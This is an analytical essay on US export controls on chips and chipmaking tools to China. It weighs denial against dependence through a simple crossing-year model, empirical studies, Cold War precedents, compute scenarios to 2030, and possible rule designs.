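A made-up example shows what a forecaster would need to get right. Suppose imports add 10 units to a rival's capability, and its domestic industry supplies the rest. That industry starts at 4 units and grows by 2 a year if imports are available, because many customers prefer the foreign product. Without imports, those customers have to buy at home, and the industry grows by 4 a year.

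If the rival can import, it has 10 + 4 + 2*t*, or 14 + 2*t*, after *t* years. Under denial it has 4 + 4*t*. The two are equal at *t* = 5.

| Year | With imports | Under denial | Effect of denial on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 10 weaker |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 6 weaker |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | None |
| 8 | 30 | 36 | 6 stronger |
| 10 | 34 | 44 | 10 stronger |

Now suppose Beijing pushes its companies equally hard to replace foreign products whether or not they can import, so that the domestic industry grows by 4 units a year either way. In year *t*, the rival then has 14 + 4*t* units if it can import and 4 + 4*t* if it cannot. Denial leaves it 10 units weaker every year.

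The crossing year is 10 divided by the extra yearly growth that controls cause. It is year 5 if the extra growth is 2 units, year 10 if it is 1 unit, and year 20 if it is half a unit. Two people can therefore agree that controls hurt China today and encourage substitution, but still disagree about the policy because they differ on how strong that encouragement is.

Leaks make things worse for the country imposing the controls. If smugglers bring in 4 of the 10 units and Beijing still pushes as hard as it would under full denial, the rival has 8 + 4*t*, and the crossing comes in year 3. Allen makes the same point about real controls, arguing that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and few of its benefits.

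The units in this example are arbitrary, and real industries do not grow in straight lines. The model also leaves out what the seller does with its revenue, and imports in it only discourage the domestic industry. Imported train designs helped China's industry, because its engineers learned a great deal from them. If engineers also learn something from finished chips or machines, denial looks better than it does in the model.

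### What Chinese firms did after 2007

The best evidence that controls speed up substitution comes from the military end-use rule of June 2007. Officials had dropped some goods from the draft, which gave economists something close to an experiment. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched the physical goods in the draft to 77 customs categories. The final rule kept 59 of these and left out 18. The paper then compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported goods from any of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported only goods from the 18.

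The data cover more than 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013. The analysis accounts for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected a whole county in a given year. If the two groups would have developed in the same way without the rule, any gap that opened after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
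| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The firms found some replacements in other countries, but not enough. They also innovated more for at least six years, with private companies accounting for most of the increase. The firms' Chinese suppliers concentrated on the controlled technologies, as one would expect after a foreign competitor leaves the market. The suppliers' patent applications in those fields rose by only about 0.07 per supplier a year, which was an increase of 361 per cent because they had hardly patented there before.

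The comparison is imperfect because officials considered military usefulness and whether China could buy the item elsewhere when choosing which goods to drop. The two groups of importers may therefore have differed in ways that affect innovation. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by pairing each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. The patent results held, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method required complete records for every firm and so used a much smaller sample. It gave increases of similar size, though several could have been due to chance.

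The supplier result is even less reliable. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the result assumes that the suppliers of that year had been suppliers all along. Chinese firms that invented a good replacement and won customers with it would be more likely to appear in the 2014 records than firms that tried and failed.

Imports also fell much more than the Commerce Department's forecast of about $5 million a year implied. Liu and colleagues suggest that many exporters could not work out which customers had military ties and gave up the sales to be safe. If they are right, the rule had a large effect partly because companies obeyed it too cautiously, and a clearer rule might have led to less substitution.

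In the model's terms, the study makes it hard to believe that controls cause no extra growth. But it counts patents and research spending, neither of which measures how good the replacements were. The study also acknowledges that it is not known whether the surge lasted or made firms much more productive, so we cannot use it to estimate the crossing year.

### Would Beijing have pushed as hard anyway?

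Beijing was already trying to develop its own chips in 2007, though with less money than today. Advocates of today's controls argue that it is now trying as hard as it can, whatever Washington does. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, rejects the idea that controls only encourage China to build a chip industry, arguing that Beijing has spent heavily on one since 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also dates a national chip policy to 2014.

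Allen goes back further, to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in chips. He also collected the research spending of eight listed Chinese toolmakers and found very fast growth both before and after the controls, with some slowing since 2021. China also came to lead in solar panels and electric cars, although Washington put no export controls on either industry, which supports his view. He accepts that the ZTE ban made Chinese leaders and companies more determined, but argues that determination is not the same as ability. The 2022 controls also took away American engineers and parts that Chinese toolmakers had relied on.

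*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a March 2026 paper by three other CSIS analysts, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the paper, Beijing had spent decades urging companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, with poor results because the foreign products were better. The controls made customers more willing to buy Chinese products, because a factory manager who might lose access to American machines has a reason to try a Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker then learns from his complaints. Chinese companies' share of their home market for chipmaking tools was 10 to 15 per cent before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025.

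Part of the disagreement comes from dates. Allen's latest market figures are for 2023, when the Chinese share was still between 10 and 15 per cent, so most of the jump came after he had finished. The delay would make sense if customers used up their stockpiles before buying Chinese tools. It also fits the opening of new plants for older chips, which need less advanced tools and which China would probably have built anyway. The analysts say the 2025 share beat Beijing's target of 30 per cent, but the target Allen quotes was for tools that make fairly advanced chips, while most of the gains were probably in tools for older ones.

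The evidence suggests that controls speed up substitution, mainly by changing what customers buy, but that much of the growth would have happened without them. If so, the crossing is some way off but still possible.

If the ZTE ban and the 2022 controls have already convinced Beijing that it must do without American technology, lifting the controls would not persuade it to slow its drive for self-sufficiency. Allen thinks nothing Washington could say would change that. Someone could therefore believe that the controls were a mistake in 2018 and still support them now, since China would take the imports and pursue self-sufficiency just as hard. The argument is weaker if Beijing would refuse the imports, because the controls would then block chips that China would not have let in anyway.

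China has also adapted in ways that have little to do with making chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often programmers copied open AI projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, copying rose by 0.143 copies a week for the average Chinese-linked project and by 0.012 for the average American one. Chinese researchers also turned towards methods that need less computing power. The paper reports this as an association and does not claim that the controls caused it, which is sensible because Chinese interest in open models was already growing fast.

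Charles Wessner, who co-wrote the March paper, returned to the subject in September in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026). He concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The model assumes no progress by the country imposing controls. Wessner's advice amounts to moving further ahead before the crossing, so that it matters less when the rival's industry catches up with where it would have been without controls.

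### The Soviet comparison

In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) of Stanford's Hoover Institution note that the United States loosened its export controls on the Soviet Union in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, yet the Soviet Union did not close the gap in advanced technology during the looser period. They conclude that a country's own organisation affects its innovation more than trade restrictions do.

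The Soviet Union was good at acquiring machines, buying them where it could and using a huge espionage programme to get the rest. But the people who had to maintain and improve a computer often had no contact with its designers, and institutes kept their results from one another. A Soviet factory could copy a machine, learn little about design from doing so, and then have to copy the next one as well.

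Levin and colleagues see some of the same faults in China, including weak links between universities and companies and heavy political direction, but they find that China has absorbed foreign technology better than the Soviet Union did. Their study draws on documents and earlier scholarship, and they cannot isolate the effect of controls from one country's experience over two decades. They wrote in April 2023, before SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chips and DeepSeek's V3, and their doubts about Chinese innovation now look weaker than their account of the Soviet Union.

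If a buyer cannot learn from what it imports, selling to it is fairly safe and refusing achieves little. A buyer that learns quickly gains more from imports, but it also copes better when they are cut off. China now looks much more like the second kind of buyer, which makes the choice between selling and refusing harder. The Hoover group prefers short, specific control lists that allies share, partly because governments struggle to enforce long ones.

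### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, has tried to quantify the present choice. *Recursive Self-Denial*, which it published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, Trump makes deals, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on renting chips, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be.

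| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

A ratio of 12 means that Chinese firms have about 8 per cent as much computing power as the United States, and a ratio of 3 means that they have a third as much. In both 2030 columns, strict enforcement leaves China with less computing power. On these figures, the crossing does not come before 2030.

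But reading down a column assumes that American policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows, which is the point in dispute. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and deals would keep it slow, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and deals with slow growth. Both give a ratio of 5. So even if the critics of denial are entirely right about substitution, China would only catch up in 2030 to where it would have been under deals, after several years with less. If they are half right, it would still be behind in 2030.

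These are estimates of computing power, and a laboratory with better engineers can do more with less of it. They also depend on enforcement that Washington has not managed so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written by analysts at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis two days after Rhodium Group's report, calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts a chip, that is roughly a million chips. Rhodium itself thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, in which Beijing keeps working towards self-reliance and Washington commits to neither course.

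### If AI can soon build better AI

How much a few years' delay matters depends on what happens in those years. Many AI researchers expect models to do more and more of the work of designing their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its own progress toward this, which CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the most important recent development involving the company. According to Rhodium, models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but they may be getting close.

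If AI systems become able to improve themselves, the leading country's systems might advance so fast that nobody could catch up, and the early years would count for nearly everything. In the model, denial leaves the rival 6 units weaker in year 2 and 10 units stronger in year 10. Suppose self-improvement has a probability *p* of settling the contest in year 2 and otherwise never settles it, in which case the balance in year 10 matters. Denial is then worth 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to the country imposing it, which is positive only if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore disagree about denial if one puts *p* at 80 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. If controls do not speed up the rival's development of substitutes at all, denial benefits the country imposing it whatever the value of *p*.

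Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for acting early, on the grounds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Anthropic also makes a safety argument. As Rhodium summarises it, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American laboratories ought to slow down, they can do so only if China slows down too. On this view, delaying China is useful even if nobody gains an advantage from it, because it gives everyone more time to be careful.

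Nvidia's Jensen Huang regards AI self-improvement as another ordinary step in the technology's development. If he is right, year 10 matters about as much as year 2, and a policy that strengthens Chinese chipmakers in the long run is not worth its short-term gains. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticises the belief that whichever country first reaches something like human-level AI will win. Nvidia would profit from more sales, and Anthropic from weaker Chinese competitors, so neither company is a neutral judge of how likely he is to be right.

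Chinese leaders do not seem to expect the AI race to end suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that they appear relaxed about American models being a year or two ahead, and are concentrating on putting AI into robots, drones and factories. They also left 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong, which they would probably not have done if they thought the next two years would decide the race.

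## Designing supply restrictions in light of the cases

A government that has chosen denial or dependence must still decide what its rule will cover, where to set the limit, whom to restrict and whether to wait for its allies. It also has to decide whether to restrict supplies to Chinese firms or those firms' sales abroad, and what would lead it to lift the restrictions.

### Know-how or products

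The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued that export controls should cover knowledge before goods. Officials call it the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the Pentagon task force behind it. Four groups of specialists from government and industry studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that a country gains most from learning how to design and manufacture a product. Nobody can take that know-how back, and the recipient can build on it, but engineers who take a finished product apart rarely discover how its maker currently produces it.

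The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Factories that a supplier builds and hands over ready to run came first, then licences with extensive teaching, then joint ventures. Trade exhibitions and sales of products without operating or maintenance data ranked near the bottom. The cases mostly fit this order. Kawasaki and Westinghouse created competitors by handing over drawings and training staff. Chinese engineers learned less from the satellites than from the reviews of failed launches.

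A Chinese chip designer learns little about how TSMC made an Nvidia H200 by buying one, but the sale can still do harm because the buyer can use the chip to train AI models. The Defense Science Board wanted officials to judge a product by what the buyer could do with it, regardless of what the buyer promised. Its task force also noted that programmers gain skills by working on a large computer. In Nvidia's case, those skills create the dependence that Howard Lutnick wanted.

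A chipmaking tool deserves more caution. The task force called a machine "keystone" equipment if it completes a production line, especially when the rest of the line is general-purpose. An advanced lithography machine comes close to meeting that definition. A supplier can also withdraw chip-design software at once but cannot remove an installed machine, as Dallas points out in *Rethinking Export Controls*. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips, though inefficiently, on older lithography machines.

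An engineer who visits to service an exported machine keeps it running and may teach the plant's staff to get more out of it. The Bucy report therefore put products that come with sophisticated maintenance know-how among the exports needing the closest scrutiny. Stopping the visits also gives a government some influence over machines already delivered. In 2025 American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict servicing in China by Tokyo Electron and by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

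James Lewis of CSIS similarly proposes selling China chips but not the technology to make them. This distinction is hard to apply because know-how has no clear boundaries. After the Bucy report, the Pentagon listed 15 broad areas of critical technology, and controls spread because the same knowledge serves civilian and military products. AI chips also blur the distinction, since Nvidia sells them as finished goods but AI laboratories use them as equipment to make their own products.

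### A fixed limit or a moving one

The old two-generation practice let China buy better machines as the industry advanced. The 2022 limits on AI chips did not rise with the industry. The Bucy report offers a way to choose between these approaches. When both countries are improving the same technology step by step, the follower will catch up to some extent anyway, so officials should compare what it would gain from a purchase with what it could soon do alone. That favours a rising limit. When the leader has made a sudden leap, officials should withhold everything essential to that leap.

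The task force also wanted consideration of how fast the other country was advancing. In 2001 China was catching up fast, so American officials would have learned more from its rate of progress than from how advanced it already was.

Triolo wants the limit on chips to move as manufacturing advances. He notes that in October 2022 Washington defined advanced processors as those made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, although the leading plants had already reached 7 and 5. He suggests 3 or 2 nanometres instead, with regular reviews and a standing panel of industry experts. This would loosen the controls a great deal, and many of the experts would presumably work for companies that want to sell to China.

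A moving limit also keeps the gap from widening, which defeats the purpose of denial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a laboratory limited to chips of a fixed quality needs 16 times as many after two years to keep up, unless it finds more efficient methods. A moving limit would spare it much of that increase.

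Chipmakers can design around fixed limits, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20, and officials end up revising them. When they did so in October 2023, the press expected further updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

The H200 rule of January 2026 covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it. This prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the rule, but it also excludes every other newer chip. That is odd, because the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, explained the rule in the press release by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS 2026).

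### Named firms or the whole country

Controls on named firms leave most trade unrestricted, but enforcing them requires officials to know who the customer is. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that, according to American officials, a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company within days, while exposing one can take years. China's Academy of Engineering Physics obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips despite being on an American blacklist. Some versions of those chips were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

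In September 2025 the United States tried to make such evasion harder with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls on listed firms to their affiliates. It suspended the rule about six weeks later.

Under a country-wide rule, officials don't have to sort civilian customers from military ones. Under the controls on AI chips, a Chinese company's subsidiary also needs the same licence wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

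Sorting customers is hard partly because Beijing encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and partly because the seller usually does the checking. The Bucy report doubted that a company would be quick to report its own customer for breaking a promise. The computer that Sun Microsystems had to recover from Changsha in 1997 shows how unreliable such promises can be. Ansari finds a similar gap in today's chip controls, which depend on verifying who is using a chip after the sale but provide no way to do so.

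A country-wide rule gives every Chinese hospital and online shop a reason to try a Chinese product. A vague rule about military customers, like the 2007 one, can have nearly the same effect.

Dallas suggests looking instead at how a firm depends on its partners. Washington could quickly cut Huawei off from design software and TSMC, and Huawei's revenue soon fell. SMIC, however, already had its machines. Its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in late 2019 to 13 billion three years later, partly because of a worldwide chip shortage and partly because Chinese companies that had lost their foreign suppliers turned to it.

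Dallas expected SMIC to do worse than Huawei in the long run, but SMIC's record sales in 2026 do not support that prediction so far. His comparison does show that two companies can respond very differently to similar restrictions. Using the comparison to design rules would require detailed knowledge of each industry.

### Alone or with allies

In 1979 GAO told Congress that controls could work only if other countries with similar products applied them too. The sale that Emcore later lost to a German company confirmed this. Acting alone can also damage a seller's reputation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a National Academy of Sciences committee found in 1987 that foreign customers were looking for other sources, partly because they no longer saw the United States as a reliable supplier.

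CoCom was the longest joint attempt to restrict exports. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno of Dartmouth College drew three lessons from it in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2025.

Control lists grow because officials find that civilian technology supports military strength, presidents add restrictions to punish bad behaviour, and politicians attack any sale that looks careless. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The current controls have grown too.

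**Restricted goods can still reach their target.** Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine at first refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spying and purchases had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

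Supply restrictions can cause disputes between allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno expect China to be harder to restrict than the Soviet Union. China is better at absorbing technology, and America's allies disagree about how dangerous it is. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by withholding minerals. The allies have no committee to coordinate their rules. When Washington announced its chip controls before its partners had agreed to theirs, Chinese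 firms stockpiled machines in the meantime.

Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom's controls probably helped the West keep its lead, and they cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that the controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. Advanced chip technology is also concentrated in the United States and a few friendly countries. Even so, they advise against a new CoCom because it would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. They prefer a short control list that allies can accept, and little use of American law against allied companies.

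Congress is moving the other way. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) describes a bill that would forbid ASML to supply Chinese customers with chipmaking machines or to maintain them there, which could cost the company as much as $9 billion in sales. In December 2026 Congress added the bill to its annual defence legislation and gave allies 150 days to match the American restrictions (Stan, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set off for Washington to lobby against the bill (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026).

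If the threat works, it will stop allied companies from taking American firms' orders. But unless the allies act sooner, the public deadline gives Chinese plants 150 days to stock up.

### Restricting supply or restricting sales

Export controls try to stop Chinese firms from getting technology. In CSIS's *Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China*, Lewis proposes restricting what they can sell. He thinks China will make progress whatever the West withholds, and that it is more dangerous as a supplier than as a customer. He therefore argues that Western governments should act together to keep out products that Chinese firms make with illicitly acquired technology. His proposal targets the point where a firm becomes a global supplier.

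Lewis's example is China's new airliner. Beijing made foreign manufacturers produce aircraft parts in China in return for access to its market, and Chinese companies learned from the work. Lewis expects Beijing to give the aircraft an advantage through subsidies and pressure on its own airlines, and he thinks restricting the aircraft's sales abroad is the only effective response.

He would justify the restrictions under Article XXI of the WTO's trade agreement, which lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. Governments would measure China's behaviour by counting hacking incidents, arrests of spies, illegal subsidies and companies' complaints, and could ease the restrictions as the numbers fell. He expects China to retaliate and thinks the West should accept the resulting harm.

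Washington has used weaker versions of this approach. The 1989 launch quotas limited a Chinese company's sales without stopping them. Bans on Huawei's equipment close particular markets to it, and the 2025 warning about Huawei's AI chips was meant to discourage buyers everywhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment among the possible penalties.

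The clear advantage of restricting Chinese firms' sales abroad is that Western suppliers keep their Chinese customers, who then have less reason to look for Chinese substitutes. It does little to prevent military use, however, because an army can buy from a domestic firm that exports nothing.

It is also difficult to decide which products Lewis's rule should cover. Kawasaki and Westinghouse signed contracts and were paid. Lewis treats joint-venture requirements as coercive, so his rule could cover the trains, but a government would then be punishing deals that other Western governments had encouraged. Western countries can refuse to buy Chinese trains, but they cannot stop other countries from buying them, as Indonesia did. Japan did better in India by offering finance, which suggests that a competing offer may be more useful than a ban when the customer is a poorer country.

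### A goal and a way out

Most of the policies in the six cases had no stated test for success. Nobody wrote down the two-generation limit, so nobody had to say what it was for or when it should end. The launch agreements, which had end dates, were the main exception.

The Bucy report similarly recommended in 1976 that the Pentagon state what each strategy could achieve over a given period, and which events should make it retreat to a less ambitious position. Such goals can be expressed in numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon studies from the 1980s estimated that the Soviet armed forces would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if they could get the technology denied to them by export controls.

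Without a test, a control can become something to trade. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing was suspending some of its controls for another two months.

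The bargain may have been worthwhile, since American factories need the minerals. But the problem of listed firms buying through affiliates has not changed, and the return of the rule that addressed it depends on trade talks.

A good test would measure whether the control still has an effect. For example, if Chinese plants can make equally good chips in large numbers, refusing to sell such chips achieves little. If officials worry that Beijing would learn from a published test what to wait for or fake, they could keep the exact figures secret and report the results to Congress. The test would work only if someone carried it out, and the Pentagon's unfinished yearly reviews are a bad precedent.

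### Two rules for AI chips

The choices fit together differently depending on the aim. Here are two possible rules for AI chips:

| | Built for denial | Built for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep China's computing power far below America's until 2030 | Keep most Chinese developers on American chips |
| Chips | Refuse everything above a fixed limit | Sell chips a generation behind the best, but better than any Chinese chip |
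| Quantity | None above the limit | As many as customers want |
| Chipmaking tools and servicing | Refuse | Refuse |
| Customers | Restrict every Chinese company, including those renting chips abroad | Exclude only named military users |
| Allies | Apply the same limits from the same day | Apply the same limits on tools |
| Licences | Rare | Last for years and are hard to revoke |
| Reason to stop | Chinese plants can supply equal chips in quantity | American chips fall below half of the Chinese market for two years |

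Both rules call for withholding chipmaking tools. Better tools would help Huawei's suppliers replace American chips, so a government that wants to keep China as a customer has as much reason to withhold the tools as one that wants to deny China chips. Selling chips while withholding tools is therefore consistent. The two aims conflict when a government applies both to the chips themselves.

Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips a year and prefer American ones because of the software. Huawei can supply 400,000 equally powerful chips. A compromise allows American companies to sell 600,000.

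| Rule | American chips sold | Huawei chips sold | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Dependence | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cap of 600,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |

The compromise gives China as much computing power as the dependence rule, and gives Huawei as many customers as the denial rule. No cap in this example achieves some of both aims. If the cap is below 600,000, China gets fewer chips, but Huawei still sells all it can make. If it is above 600,000, Huawei loses customers, but China already has all the chips it wants. In practice, demand is less clear-cut, and Beijing can order companies to buy from Huawei.

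The January 2026 rule has this weakness and a second one. China's allowance depends on how many of the same chips Americans buy, so it will stop growing as Americans switch to newer chips. A Chinese manager deciding whether to rewrite his company's software for Huawei's chips can see that the American supply will run out.

Switching between the aims over time does similar damage. The H20 reversals gave Chinese buyers reason to doubt future supplies. They also gave Nvidia reason to think the next ban might be temporary, and to keep lobbying and designing chips for China.

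Even a well-written dependence rule might now fail, because Beijing has blocked most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. A denial rule does not need Beijing's consent, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines that China cannot yet replace.
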